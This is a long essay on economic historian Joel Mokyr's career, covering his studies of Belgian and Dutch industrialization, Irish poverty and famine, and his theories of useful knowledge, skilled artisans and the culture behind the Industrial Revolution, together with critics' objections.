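# Joel Mokyr: the career, books and public views of an economic historian

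## Education and the first studies of industrialization and famine, 1946–1985

Joel Mokyr is an economic historian at Northwestern University. Most of his work concerns how some societies began to grow richer and then kept going. For most of history, income per person rose for a few decades at best and then stopped. Sustained growth, which continues for generations, is only about two centuries old. It followed the Industrial Revolution, the change from hand production to machines and factories that began in Britain in the second half of the 18th century. Economists agree that innovation drives long-run growth, but the economic historian Mark Koyama points out in Econlib's biography of Mokyr that they have had much more trouble explaining why some societies innovate more than others. People read Mokyr mainly for his answer to that question, which brought him half of the 2025 Nobel Memorial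 Prize in Economic Sciences for identifying, in the words of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Joel Mokyr* page, "the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress".

Mokyr trained in cliometrics, the study of economic history using economic theory and statistics, which its practitioners also called the New Economic History. His first two books are cliometric studies of poor or slow-growing places, and invention plays little part in either.

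Mokyr was born in Leiden on 26 July 1946 to Dutch Jews who had survived the Holocaust, and he spent his first nine years in Utrecht. His father died early and left a large library on European and American history. Mokyr was reading those books by the age of five, according to Kulke (2026) in *The Optimistic Economist*, a profile for Northwestern's magazine. In 1955 his mother took the family to Haifa, where he finished school and did his military service. On his first day at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, he heard Emmanuel Sivan, later a historian of the Middle East, lecture on England before and after the conquest of 1066. He recalled in a Nobel Week conversation, *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr* (2025), that he went home and wrote to his mother that he wanted to become a university professor like Sivan. He took his BA in economics and history in 1968. He chose economics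 for his doctorate partly because an economist who failed as an academic could find other work.

Mokyr earned an MPhil in 1972 and a PhD in 1974 at Yale, where his dissertation committee was chaired by William N. Parker, who helped build up cliometrics. Northwestern hired him as an assistant professor in 1974, and he has stayed there since. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he became an associate professor in 1978, professor of economics in 1980, and professor of economics and history in 1981. The Balzan Foundation's *Bio-bibliography* lists the same degrees and nearly the same sequence of posts. Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Joel Mokyr* page lists him as an associate professor until 1988 and adds a master's degree from Jerusalem, but his own CV is the more reliable source.

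### Belgium and the Netherlands

Mokyr's dissertation, "Industrial Growth and Stagnation in the Low Countries, 1800–1850", became his first book, *Industrialization in the Low Countries, 1795–1850*, in 1976. He had already set out the core of the argument in a Yale discussion paper, *The Industrial Revolution in the Low Countries* (1972).

Belgium and the Netherlands make a good comparison because they are neighbours of similar size with overlapping languages, and they formed one kingdom from Napoleon's fall until the Belgian revolution of 1830. Yet by the 1840s Belgium was the most industrialized country on the Continent, while the Netherlands had hardly started. Mechanized cotton spinning reached Ghent in 1798, when Lieven Bauwens smuggled a spinning machine out of England. By 1810 the city had 115,000 spindles and about 10,000 workers tending them. In 1846 Belgium had 1,514 steam engines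 totalling 37,007 horsepower. In 1853 the Netherlands, with about two thirds of Belgium's population, had 392 engines totalling about 7,200 horsepower.

Historians had several explanations for the gap, and Mokyr thought each of them partial. Belgium's coal and iron, which the Netherlands almost entirely lacked, explained only some of it, because Belgium's wool and cotton mills used imported raw materials, steam power spread only after about 1825, and the Dutch had cheap energy of their own in peat and wind. French annexation in 1795 opened a huge market to Belgian manufacturers, which helps explain the early years but not the decades after Napoleon, when the gap kept growing. Some Dutch historians blamed their own businessmen, whom one of them described as content with a normal profit and free to spend their leisure on poetry. Mokyr gave this some weight, though he noted that entrepreneurs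 can move and that many pioneers of Belgian industry were English. Government policy made the gap harder to explain, because King William I, a Dutch Protestant, put part of his private fortune into Belgian industry but did not start the same kind of firms at home.

Mokyr argued that wages explained why Belgium and the Netherlands industrialized differently. In much of the Belgian countryside, families with too little land spun, wove or made nails at home and sold the goods to buy food. This cottage work paid very little, but an extra spinner could always earn about as much as the last one, so a factory owner who matched those earnings could keep hiring without raising wages. Dutch farming was more productive and the countryside far less crowded, with about 41 rural inhabitants per square kilometre against 79 in the south, and there was little cottage industry. When a Flemish gentleman asked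 the Dutch statesman van Hogendorp what northern peasants did if they neither spun nor wove, he replied that they made butter and cheese.

To get from low wages to fast industrialization, Mokyr needed two assumptions. First, manufacturers could not borrow for long-term investment, so apart from the very first factories they paid for new machines out of past profits. Second, the new technology came built into the machines, so a country could adopt it only as fast as it could accumulate them. The growth rate of the factory sector then equals the share of profits that owners reinvest multiplied by the rate of profit on their capital:

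growth rate = share reinvested × profit rate

In a hypothetical example, a wage one quarter lower doubles the growth rate of machinery. Suppose a factory worker produces goods worth 100 a year with machinery that cost 200, and the owner reinvests all the profit. At a wage of 80, the profit is 20, or 10% of the capital, so the stock of machinery grows by 10% a year. At a wage of 60, the profit is 40 and the stock grows by 20% a year. After ten years, the high-wage country has 2.6 times the machinery it started with, and the low-wage country has 6.2 times.

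In Mokyr's own equations the effect is larger still, because workers also build the machines. He wrote the profit rate as

profit rate = n × m × (c/b − 1)

where c is a factory worker's output, b the wage, n the number of workers per machine and m the number of machines one worker can build in a year. If the wage falls from 80 to 60, machinery that cost 200 now costs 150, and a profit of 40 is a return of nearly 27%. At a wage above 100 nobody builds the factory at all. Mokyr allowed for both possibilities, a high-wage country that industrializes slowly and one that does not industrialize. He also expected the advantage to fade: in the long run wages rise or the price of factory goods falls, and the extra profit disappears.

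His evidence came from the industrial survey of 1819, which the Dutch government, then ruling both countries, actually carried out in 1820. One government had collected all the figures, so they were easier to compare than most, which come from two statistical offices that counted differently. Adult workers earned an average of 74.8 cents a day in the northern provinces and 47.8 in the southern ones, ranging from 94.2 cents in North Holland to 32.3 in West Flanders. North Brabant and Overijssel, the northern provinces with cottage industry, had fairly low wages (55.2 and 58.2 cents), and modern Dutch industry began there in the 1830s. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, since the same pattern appears inside the Netherlands, where national character or national policy cannot explain it.

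Mokyr called the figures crude approximations. He noted that officials seem to have given large and small firms equal weight in the averages, that some employers paid partly in goods, and that the survey came at the end of a long depression. Hainaut is a bigger problem for the low-wage explanation, because it was one of the three regions where Belgian industry began, yet workers there earned 77.1 cents, more than the northern average. Mokyr attributed this in part to coal mines, which traditionally paid well. That may be so, but low wages do not explain why coal and iron, a large part of Belgium's industrialization, grew in Hainaut.

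Julienne Laureyssens, a historian of Belgian banking at the University of Manitoba, made a broader version of this objection. In *Mokyr's Early Industrialization Model and the New Economic History Method*, Laureyssens (1980) argued that the model applies only to textiles. In coal mining, fragmented property rights held back investment until capitalists with ties to banks created modern corporations. Once mines and ironworks had access to investment banks, the model's assumption that firms grew only from their own profits no longer held. She found the model too simple even for textiles. Mokyr treated factory goods and cottage goods as the same product, but until the late 1820s the factories mostly made yarn, which cottage weavers bought, so the two sectors were supplier and customer more than rivals.

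Laureyssens also doubted that countries were the right unit of comparison. Early industry ran in a belt from northern France through Belgium to the Rhineland and Alsace, and she thought a useful comparison would explain why this belt industrialized and neighboring regions did not. She called the book's tone arrogant and suspected that it had put off readers in Belgium. But she credited Mokyr with showing what formal economics could add. Historians had wondered whether wool manufacturers paid for machinery by reducing the money they had tied up in materials and stock. Mokyr worked out that a growing mill would need more capital for both, and confirmed this with another historian's figures.

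Her criticism seems right about mining and metals, but it does not undermine the wage argument as an explanation of why textile mills spread faster in Flanders than in Holland. Neither she nor Mokyr said much about where the machines came from. Mokyr took the technology as given, an import from England, and made its origins his subject only after 1985.

### Irish poverty and the famine

Ireland had no industrial revolution, even though its workers were among the poorest in western Europe and many of its counties had cottage industry. This makes it an awkward case for the idea that cheap labour attracts factories. Mokyr compared Ireland with the Netherlands in a 1980 article, and by then Ireland had become his main project.

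In the second half of the 1840s, potato blight destroyed the crop the Irish poor depended on. About three million people lived largely on potatoes, according to *Ireland's Great Famine*, an article on the economic history site EH.net. The blight struck much of Europe, but it caused a disaster on this scale only in Ireland, because poor families there had no cheaper food to fall back on. Any explanation of the famine therefore has to account for this earlier poverty.

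The standard explanation was overpopulation. It goes back to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population tends to grow until it presses on the supply of food. Because of diminishing returns, each additional worker on the same land adds less to the harvest. Malthus wrote in 1817 that a great part of the Irish population ought to be swept from the soil. Others disagreed from the start and pointed to undrained land and centuries of misgovernment. In *Malthusian Models and Irish History*, Mokyr (1980) remarked that the two sides had argued for more than a century with hardly any systematic use of numbers.

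Mokyr built a test from the 1841 census and other sources, with Ireland's 32 counties as his observations. If overpopulation caused poverty, counties with more farmland per rural inhabitant should have had higher incomes. He checked this with regressions, which estimate how one quantity varies with another while holding other factors constant, in this case including land quality and the amount of capital, such as livestock, per worker. Contrary to Malthus's theory, counties with more land per person tended, if anything, to be poorer. Large towns could not explain this result, because he had divided the land by the rural population only.

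Mokyr also tested the other half of the theory, that economic conditions governed population growth through marriage and births. The results were mixed. Where rural industry was important, men were more likely to marry, but women married later after accounting for the men's behaviour, and the net effect on births was indistinguishable from zero. Literacy, housing and farm size predicted birth rates well, while income mostly did not. He also found little support for the popular idea that the potato had caused the population boom by letting couples feed a family from a small plot. After finishing the article, he examined infant deaths, which fitted Malthus better.

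Mokyr wrote that better data or methods might reverse his main finding, although he thought this unlikely. Malthus described a process that unfolds over time, but Mokyr had data for only one year, so he treated richer and poorer counties as if they were at different points in one history. This was risky because it works only if people did not move too much between counties. In 1841 almost 5% of the Irish lived outside the county of their birth, a share he considered tolerable.

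The full study, *Why Ireland Starved*, appeared in 1983. In it, Mokyr rejected overpopulation, a bad system of land tenure and malicious exploitation by the British as explanations. His own explanation was low labour productivity and too little investment in physical capital, which he traced to Ireland's social and political structure, above all the continual conflict between landlords and tenants. This also suggests how Ireland can be reconciled with the Belgian model, since low wages produce high profits only if output per worker does not fall in proportion.

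Mokyr also estimated how many people the famine killed, county by county. His lower figure, about 1.1 million, counts deaths above the normal level. The upper one, about 1.5 million, adds the births that the famine prevented, so it measures lost population rather than deaths. Ireland had 8.2 million people in 1841, so even on the lower figure more than one person in eight died. The estimates are weakest on emigration, because records of departures from each county are poor and every emigrant wrongly counted as a resident who disappeared adds a death. In *Fertility trends, excess mortality, and the Great Irish Famine*, Boyle and Ó Gráda (1986) separately arrived at similar figures of one million deaths, excluding those among emigrants, and more than 300,000 missing births.

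The economic historian Peter Solar soon challenged the book's statistics in *Why Ireland Starved* (1984), an article subtitled "A Critical Review of the Econometric Results". The same issue of *Irish Economic and Social History* carried Mokyr's *Reply to Peter Solar* (1984). A revised paperback of the book followed in 1985. Its result on overpopulation is less clear-cut than the one in the 1980 article. Population pressure seems to go with poverty in several of the regressions, but the link appears or disappears depending on which other factors are included. Mokyr still concluded that the simple Malthusian account failed.

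Land quality turned out to be the most serious problem. People crowd onto good land, so a densely settled county may be rich because its soil is rich, and counting people per acre will then hide any damage from crowding. In 1989 the economist McGregor argued that the Irish figures looked more Malthusian with a better measure of quality. Fernihough and Ó Gráda (2022), in *Population and Poverty in Ireland on the Eve of the Great Famine*, took up the point with 2,437 parishes instead of 32 counties, and measured land by its taxable value. In their example, Kilpatrick in Cork had four times as many people per acre as Kilteevoge in Donegal. But Kilteevoge's land was so poor that the parish was more crowded relative to land value, with 1.1 people per pound against 0.8 in Kilpatrick.

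With this correction, parishes under more population pressure did have worse housing and more illiteracy, the two signs of poverty that the census recorded. So Mokyr's surprising finding that crowded places were no poorer has not held up. His conclusion has held up better, since population pressure accounted for only 14% of the variation in poor housing that the regression explained, and 16% for illiteracy. Distance from British markets, roughly measured by longitude, accounted for 30% for housing. Fernihough and Ó Gráda also estimate that if the population had stayed at its 1800 level of five million, poor housing and illiteracy would each have been only about 2.5 percentage points lower in 1841. Ó Gráda has written many papers with Mokyr and is not a hostile critic, but he could well have found a large effect in the parish data if there had been one.

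Three decades after his first critique, Solar (2015) objected in *Why Ireland Starved and the Big Issues in Pre-Famine Irish Economic History* that Irish counties differed from one another much less than Ireland differed from the rest of Europe. Finer data cannot meet this objection, because a comparison among counties can show why Mayo was poorer than Antrim and still miss why the whole island had so many people and depended so heavily on one crop. British rule is the obvious example of a factor such a comparison can miss, since every county was under it. Solar thought that Mokyr had neither fully worked out nor tested how 17th-century land transfers shaped the later Irish economy.

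## Northwestern, Tel Aviv and the books on technology, 1986–2008

In the late 1980s Mokyr began to ask where new machines come from, a question he had left aside in his study of Belgium, and he has worked on it ever since. By 2008 he had written two books on it: *The Lever of Riches* (1990), a history of invention from antiquity to 1914, and *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), a theory of the knowledge that invention depends on.

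### The Lever of Riches

An economy can raise output per person by giving each worker more land and machinery, or by finding ways to produce more with what it already has. Adding machinery cannot sustain growth for long, because of diminishing returns. In *Economic growth in history and in theory*, the economic historian Gregory Clark (1993) estimated that American output per person had reached about 20 times the British level of 1700, and attributed almost all such growth to better production methods. In *The Lever of Riches*, Mokyr asked why some societies have been so much better than others at finding such methods.

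He divided inventions into two types, which he thought had different causes. A macroinvention is a radical new technique without clear precedent, such as the printing press. A microinvention is a small improvement to an existing technique. Econlib's example is rubber tires, one of the many improvements the automobile needed before it could transform transport. People make microinventions on purpose, to cut costs or sell more, so patents and profits affect how many appear. Macroinventions depend much more on luck. Each one makes a new set of improvements possible, and without new macroinventions the improvements to old techniques eventually run out. A macroinvention also needs microinventions to have any effect. Leonardo da Vinci designed machines that could have worked, but his contemporaries ignored them because no craftsmen could build and refine them.

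Mokyr used biological evolution as a model for this process. In his analogy, an idea about how to make something corresponds to a gene, and people carry it in their brains. The idea changes as people use it and teach it to others, partly by accident and partly by design, and only some of the new versions survive. Microinventions correspond to small mutations and macroinventions to rare large ones. If this is right, societies differ largely in how they treat new ideas once somebody has had them. Mokyr did not think the analogy was exact. In a later paper, *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (1999), he pointed out that people can acquire and discard knowledge during their lives, which no animal can do with its DNA.

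His historical comparisons show why he looked beyond intelligence and learning. The Greeks and Romans were excellent mathematicians, builders and administrators, but they lacked the horse collar, the horseshoe, the stirrup, the windmill and the compass. Medieval Europeans, whom historians once considered backward, had all five, though some had come from Asia. As Clark reads him, Mokyr thought the ancients lacked them because their societies honored achievement in war, politics and philosophy and cared little about better ways of farming or making cloth. China made steady technical progress until about 1400 and then stagnated for centuries. In Mokyr's account, the Chinese state had done much to promote new techniques, and when it lost interest nobody else took over. Britain's advantage in the Industrial Revolution was that it had more of the skilled mechanics who could make an invention work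 and then improve it. Big ideas also came from France, which produced chlorine bleaching and the Jacquard loom.

China's loss of creativity fits a wider pattern. The historian of technology Donald Cardwell had observed that no country stays highly inventive for long, and Mokyr wrote a 1994 article on the political causes of this pattern, which he called Cardwell's law. New techniques reduce the value of old skills and equipment, so people who have them have a reason to resist. A society that has grown rich through invention has many such people, and they are often powerful enough to succeed. French armourers helped to defeat an early attempt to make muskets from interchangeable parts, and the Jacquard loom needed military protection from the weavers of Lyon. Europe as a whole stayed inventive because it had many competing states, so when one became conservative, inventors could work in another.

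Clark admired Mokyr's knowledge of technology but thought he failed to answer the question he posed in the book. Mokyr considered nutrition, religion, attitudes to risk, property rights, war and politics, and concluded that all of them can matter. He did not estimate how much any of them did, so a reader cannot tell whether a good patent system could make up for a rigid religion. Clark thought the evolutionary model was so general that no evidence could count against it. He also questioned the claim that some societies are more receptive to macroinventions than others. Mokyr based this claim on their clustering in the late Middle Ages and again in the Industrial Revolution. But random events cluster too, and Mokyr did not test whether these clusters were larger than chance would produce. Clark concluded that Mokyr was too reasonable, or "just not crazed enough for the task".

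Clark seems right that the book gives no way to weigh one cause against another, which is a serious gap in a book about causes. The distinction between macroinventions and microinventions does not depend on such weighing. It helps explain why inventive periods before 1750 faded out, but not why the one that began in Britain continued.

### The Gifts of Athena

Mokyr's explanation in *The Gifts of Athena* is that people began to understand why their techniques worked. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences later emphasized this idea when it gave him the Nobel Prize.

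Mokyr started from useful knowledge, a term he took from the economist Simon Kuznets, and divided it into two parts. Propositional knowledge is about how nature behaves. It includes science, but also a sailor's knowledge of ocean currents, a carpenter's sense of how much weight a beam will bear, and theories that later turned out to be wrong. Prescriptive knowledge is instructions for doing something, such as a recipe or a design. In his 1999 paper, he borrowed the philosopher Michael Polanyi's way of telling them apart, which is that a statement about nature is right or wrong, while an action succeeds or fails. Patent law similarly lets an inventor patent a new technique but not a discovery about nature.

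The propositional knowledge behind a technique is its epistemic base. The person using the technique does not need this knowledge. A plumber can fix a leak without studying hydraulics, and Mokyr admitted that he barely understood the computer he was typing on. But somebody had to understand electronics before anyone could build that computer. Simpler techniques can have a very narrow base, or none if beaver dams count as techniques. Before 1750, people made iron without metallurgy, dyed cloth without organic chemistry and treated patients without knowing about microbes. They still made important inventions by trial and error. However, someone who does not know why a technique works has little idea what to try next, and lucky finds become rarer as the easy ones run out.

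A wider base makes the search less blind, and the results of the search can widen the base further. Mokyr called this positive feedback, in which "growth in one increases the marginal product of the other". Koschnick (2025) describes one example, the waterwheel, in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, drawing on the work of the historian Terry Reynolds. Traditional millwrights changed one feature of a wheel and checked whether it ran better, and their wheels captured about 30–40% of the water's energy. In the 18th century, mathematicians including Antoine Parent and Leonhard Euler tried to calculate how a wheel ought to perform. Their first predictions were usually wrong, because nobody had a full theory of moving water. But the disagreements gave engineers such as John Smeaton specific questions, which they answered by building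 working models and measuring the results. Their measurements then helped the theorists correct their equations. The best new designs captured 60–80% of the energy, about twice as much as the traditional wheels.

Feedback can also be negative. Early scientists believed that nature abhors a vacuum, which implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height. Anyone who relied on this found that the pump failed above about ten metres.

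In Mokyr's framework, a society knows something if at least one of its members knows it or one of its books contains it. It therefore also matters how much time and money everyone else needs to find it out, which he called the access cost. Secrecy, technical jargon and unreliable sources raise this cost, while printing, experts and good indexes lower it. If the cost is high enough, the knowledge may as well not exist. Mokyr thought this had been a danger in the ancient world, where a small elite controlled much of what people knew, and in China, where the imperial bureaucracy did.

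Steel shows how low access costs could become and how long the benefits could take to arrive. In 1786 three French scientists established that steel's properties depend on its carbon content. The revolutionary government later had them write a 34-page guide to steelmaking and distributed 15,000 copies, and British reference works included the finding by the 1820s. In *Knowledge, Enlightenment, and the Industrial Revolution*, Mokyr (2007) argued that progress in steel would have been hard without this knowledge, but Henry Bessemer and Robert Mushet made that progress only many years later.

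Mokyr calls the broader change the Industrial Enlightenment, the 18th-century effort to apply the methods and findings of science to production. It brought scholars together with people who made things. Societies offered prizes for solving practical problems, lecturers toured with demonstrations, and encyclopedias described the trades. Scientists also began to choose more practical problems. Euler worked on ship design and lenses, and the Scottish mathematician Colin MacLaurin found a way to measure the molasses in irregular barrels.

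The pursuit of useful knowledge brought few practical benefits for a long time. Apart from the lightning rod, research on electricity did almost nothing for the economy until the telegraph of the late 1830s, and Mokyr doubted that the many books on scientific farming raised productivity in the short run. He found it astonishing that people's faith in useful knowledge survived so many disappointments.

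### Did science matter to the first machines?

The most famous inventions of the early Industrial Revolution fit this theory poorly. James Hargreaves was a tinkerer, and his spinning jenny, which let one worker spin several threads at once, used no new scientific principle. In 2007 the journal *History of Science* published four historians' essays on *The Gifts of Athena*. Two of them, Maxine Berg and Liliane Hilaire-Pérez, thought Mokyr gave too little credit to artisans, who improved techniques by copying one another and carried their skills from place to place.

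In his reply, Mokyr accepted that many early inventions, especially in textiles, came from dexterity, intuition and experience, but he argued that artisans alone could not have kept the Industrial Revolution going. Europe had had skilled artisans for centuries, and they had moved around for most of that time, so they cannot explain why technological progress sped up after 1750. India and China had them too. Artisans are good at making small improvements to what they already do, but Mokyr thought a society that relies only on them will eventually stop improving unless outsiders keep supplying it with new knowledge. He added that science reached even the cotton mills fairly soon.

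This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory less ambitious, because science then explains only why the Industrial Revolution did not end like earlier bursts of invention, not how it began. Mokyr also argued that France had many skilled artisans yet struggled for decades to build steam engines. But France also had many scientists, so the example counts against his own theory too. In the same reply he attributed part of Britain's lead to its better craftsmen. In 1999 he had written that his theory might explain why the Industrial Revolution happened in western Europe, but not why it happened in Britain rather than in France or the Netherlands.

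Mokyr's broad definitions are another difficulty. He counted artisans' own understanding of their materials as propositional knowledge, so almost any invention can be said to have some epistemic base. A reviewer for the Independent Institute called the claim that growth comes from useful knowledge "trite" when stated so baldly, though he thought the book excelled in developing it. The claim about feedback is more specific, because it implies that the two kinds of knowledge began to reinforce each other only in the 18th century.

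For more than twenty years nobody tested this with numbers. Koschnick, an economist at the University of Southern Denmark, has now done so with about 286,000 titles printed between 1600 and 1800, along with short descriptions of patents. Titles in this period averaged 55 words and read like abstracts. He used a language model trained on historical text to measure how similar they were. A title counts as innovative if it resembles what its field published over the next 20 years more than what the field had published before. A title with an average similarity of 0.6 to later titles and 0.5 to earlier ones scores 1.2. Koschnick measured in a similar way how much each title drew on the other kind of knowledge, then checked whether titles that drew on it more were more innovative than others in the same field and year.

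Before 1720, technical works that drew more on propositional knowledge were less innovative. Some proposed things that made no economic sense, such as melting metal with a burning glass. The relationship turned positive around 1740, and by 1760–1779 twice as much borrowing from propositional knowledge was associated with a 10.6% higher innovation score for technical works. For propositional works that borrowed from technical ones, there was no clear relationship before 1740, but by 1760–1779 twice as much borrowing was associated with an 8.3% higher score. Borrowing from poetry, drama or travel writing showed no such pattern, so Koschnick's results are less likely to reflect only a change in how people wrote.

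The timing fits Mokyr's account very well, but I am more cautious about the size of the effect. The innovation score has a correlation of only 0.02 with later citations of 18th-century patents, although those citations are sparse. Koschnick says his estimates are associations and do not show that borrowing caused innovation. They also stop around 1780, before most of the growth that the theory is supposed to explain. Koschnick thanks Mokyr for his encouragement and spent part of 2022 at Northwestern, so a replication by someone with no connection to Mokyr or Northwestern would be useful.

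### Posts, editing and students

Mokyr wrote both books at Northwestern, where he became the Robert H. Strotz Professor of Arts and Sciences in 1994. He chaired the economics department from 1998 to 2001 and was the founding director of the Center for Economic History. In 2001 he also became a Sackler Professorial Fellow at Tel Aviv University's Eitan Berglas School of Economics, where he had already taught as a visitor. Tel Aviv University now lists him as Senior Professor by Special Appointment. The head of the Berglas School said in *Sackler Visiting Professor Joel Mokyr Wins Balzan Prize* (2015) that Mokyr keeps in touch with its students after he goes home.

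He has edited Princeton University Press's series on economic history since 1993, and was still a co-editor in late 2025. He co-edited the *Journal of Economic History* from 1994 to 1998 and was editor in chief of the five-volume *Oxford Encyclopedia of Economic History*, published in 2003. In 2002–03 he was president of the Economic History Association. The editing jobs gave him a say in which books and articles were published, but it is hard to tell how much his choices changed the field.

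According to Econlib, Mokyr has had more than 65 doctoral students. His CV lists 53 who had finished by early 2024, and about 40 of them first took a job at a university, mostly teaching economics. Economics departments hire few historians, so this is a large contribution from one adviser. One student, Avner Greif, wrote his dissertation on medieval trade, using game theory and documents from a Cairo synagogue. Greif told Kulke that Mokyr claimed to know nothing about either subject but agreed to read his work. Mokyr said the first paper might contain some good ideas, "but you hide them well". Greif and Ran Abramitzky, another of Mokyr's students, both became professors at Stanford.

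*The Lever of Riches* shared the Schumpeter Prize in 1990 and won the Economic History Association's Ranki Prize in 1992. *The Gifts of Athena* won the American Political Science Association's Don K. Price Prize for books on science and technology policy. In 2006 the Royal Dutch Academy of Sciences awarded Mokyr the Heineken Prize for History. In his prize lecture, he asked why Europe had an Enlightenment, which neither book had explained.

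## Culture, skills and the comparison with China, 2009–2025

In *The Enlightened Economy* (2009), Mokyr examined why Britain industrialized first, and in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) he turned to the origins of the Enlightenment. *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), written with his former student Avner Greif and the Italian economist Guido Tabellini, goes back to the year 1000, when China was far ahead of Europe, and examines why China fell behind.

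### Why Britain led

*The Enlightened Economy*, a history of the British economy from 1700 to 1850, begins with the claim that economic change depends, "more than economists think, on what people believe". Mokyr argued that Enlightenment thinkers persuaded educated people that material progress was possible and that science should serve it. But the French believed this too, and they were good inventors. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) cites a list of major inventions, on which about 43% of those made between 1776 and 1825 were British. That is a large share for one country, but smaller than Britain's industrial lead would suggest.

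Mokyr still thought, as he had in *The Lever of Riches*, that Britain's real advantage was its skilled craftsmen. A Swiss manufacturer who visited in 1766 said that a perfect product had to be invented in France and worked out in England. Mokyr (2021) argued in the *Journal of the British Academy* that this skill came mainly from apprenticeship. English guilds were weak, so a growing trade could take on more apprentices quickly.

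The economic historian Robert Allen offered a rival explanation in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, also published in 2009. He argued that British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so it was profitable to replace workers with machines and fuel. For example, a machine that costs 10 a year to run and does the work of one person saves money where a worker costs 12 a year but loses money where a worker costs 8. Inventors therefore had a reason to develop such machines in Britain, and other countries adopted them only after British engineers had made them cheap enough to be profitable at lower wages.

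Clark (2012), in *Review Essay*, called Mokyr's approach "idealist" and compared it with several recent "materialist" explanations. According to *The Last Crusade*, a blog essay on the dispute, Mokyr called Allen's theory "bogus" in a podcast interview. In *The Lever of Riches* he had cited a finding that only 3.7% of British patentees gave saving labour as their aim. This is weak evidence against Allen's theory, since inventors risked trouble if they announced that a machine would put people out of work.

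Mokyr, Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda made a better argument in 2014. They accepted that British workers earned more than French ones, but argued that they also produced more because they were better fed and trained. Labour would then have cost employers less per unit of output in Britain than in France, giving them no special reason to replace workers with machines. Other historians have since questioned Allen's wage figures.

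### The test on English counties

Kelly and his co-authors then tested how much skills mattered by comparing 41 English counties. They reasoned that as roads and canals improved in the 18th century, counties with poor soil began to buy food from elsewhere and turned to manufacturing. Much of this work, such as making nails, taught people little, but watchmaking, toolmaking and iron founding trained people who could later build machinery. If this is right, textile mills should have spread fastest in counties that had both low wages and many mechanics.

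The spinning jenny needed only a competent carpenter to build it, but Richard Arkwright's water frame had metal rollers and gears that had to mesh exactly. Insurers called a mill's machinery its "clockmaker's work". At one textile mill in 1799, this machinery was insured for £950 of the £2,950 total, and the equipment that supplied the power for £350.

Kelly and colleagues used the 1831 census to find the share of men in each county who worked in textiles, and farm labourers' pay in the 1760s to measure wages. Nobody had counted mechanics in the 18th century, so the three economists used the 1851 census, which recorded people's age, occupation and birthplace, to count the men over 60 born in each county who were mechanics or toolmakers. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the late 1790s.

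Skills, wages and access to markets together explained about 70% of the variation in textile employment. The textile share was an estimated 2% higher for each 1% increase in skills and 6% lower for each 1% increase in wages (elasticities of about 2 and −6). Compared with an otherwise similar county, one with 10% more mechanics would have a textile share about 21% larger, and one with 10% higher wages would have a share about 44% smaller. The wage elasticity is imprecisely estimated and could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to −10.

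Literacy, local banks, water power and distance from coal had no clear effect. Gloucestershire, the leading woollen county in the mid-18th century, had few mechanics and lost the industry to West Yorkshire, which had many. In trades that had hardly mechanized, such as shoemaking and woodworking, the number of mechanics made no difference, as the theory predicts.

Coal did matter for metalworking, which was concentrated near coalfields, especially in three West Midlands counties. Kelly and his co-authors think coal also helped textiles indirectly, because cheap heat had let metalworkers build up their skills over centuries.

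The result on wages resembles Mokyr's finding, almost fifty years earlier, that Belgian factories spread fastest where labour was cheap. It poses a problem for Allen's theory, because if expensive labour encouraged mechanization, the high-wage south of England should have mechanized first. But his theory is about differences between countries, and the costs of coal and labour may have varied little within England compared with the gap between England and France.

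The comparison also bears on an old puzzle about living standards. Average real wages in England hardly rose between the 1760s and the 1830s, because pay and prices both rose by about half. But pay rose by 80–90% in the industrializing counties and by only 15–25% in the farming ones. This implies that real wages rose by more than a fifth in the industrializing counties and fell by about a fifth in the farming ones.

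The harder problem is that new mills could have attracted mechanics or led local men to become mechanics. To deal with this, Kelly and his co-authors used the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, before most mills existed. Low fees suggest that many masters were competing for apprentices. When Kelly and his co-authors used only the differences in skill that these fees predict, the elasticity rose from about 2.1 to 3.2, with a much wider margin of error. *The Last Crusade* objects that the number of masters may have depended on the growth of textiles or trade, in which case the fees do not solve the problem.

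Another weakness of the census is that it recorded what these men did in 1851, half a century after they were trained. A blacksmith who switched to building machines because the cotton mills needed them would count as a skilled mechanic of the 1790s. Kelly and his co-authors acknowledge that many people changed trades in this way. They also found that the numbers of watchmakers, gunsmiths and locksmiths predicted very little, which is surprising if those trades supplied the first machine builders. The data show convincingly that mechanics and mills were concentrated in the same places, but they are much weaker evidence that the mechanics came first.

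The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson think foreign trade came first, before culture and skills. In their view, slavery and the Atlantic cotton trade supplied raw materials and capital, and industry then created the demand for skilled workers.

Comparing English counties also cannot show why England was ahead of France, much as Solar complained that comparing Irish counties could not explain Irish poverty. The best evidence on this in the 2020 paper is that highly skilled workers earned considerably less in England than in France, and some of them moved to France from the mid-18th century on, as one would expect if England had more of them. The three have also been preparing a book on the question, *Why Britain?*

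The final version, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* with the same main conclusions. Critics of *The Gifts of Athena* had complained that Mokyr gave artisans too little credit, but science plays almost no part in this paper. He and his co-authors still say that artisans could not have produced the Industrial Revolution alone, a claim the county figures do not test.

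### A Culture of Growth

In *A Culture of Growth*, Mokyr asked where the Enlightenment's faith in useful knowledge came from. He defined culture as the beliefs, values and preferences that people learn from one another, that some part of society shares and that can affect behaviour. He distinguished it from institutions, the rules and incentives that people face and cannot change on their own. People partly choose their culture, so it can change quickly. Mokyr was particularly interested in the growing belief that humans can understand nature and should use what they learn to improve their lives. At first only a small elite needed to believe this.

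Mokyr described intellectual life as a market for ideas. Thinkers produce more ideas than a society can absorb, so they compete to persuade others. Those who succeed gain a reputation, which can bring a patron, an income and time to work. People judge ideas partly on evidence, but they also prefer ideas that fit what they already think, that most people around them accept, or that come from someone prestigious.

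In *Culture, Growth, and Economic Thought* (2017), an article on the book, Mokyr uses the example of germs to show that even a correct idea can be rejected if the evidence for it is weak. An Italian doctor proposed in 1546 that small organisms cause infection, and in 1687 another described the mites that cause scabies. Neither could prove the general point, and most doctors went on blaming the body's humours until the middle of the 19th century.

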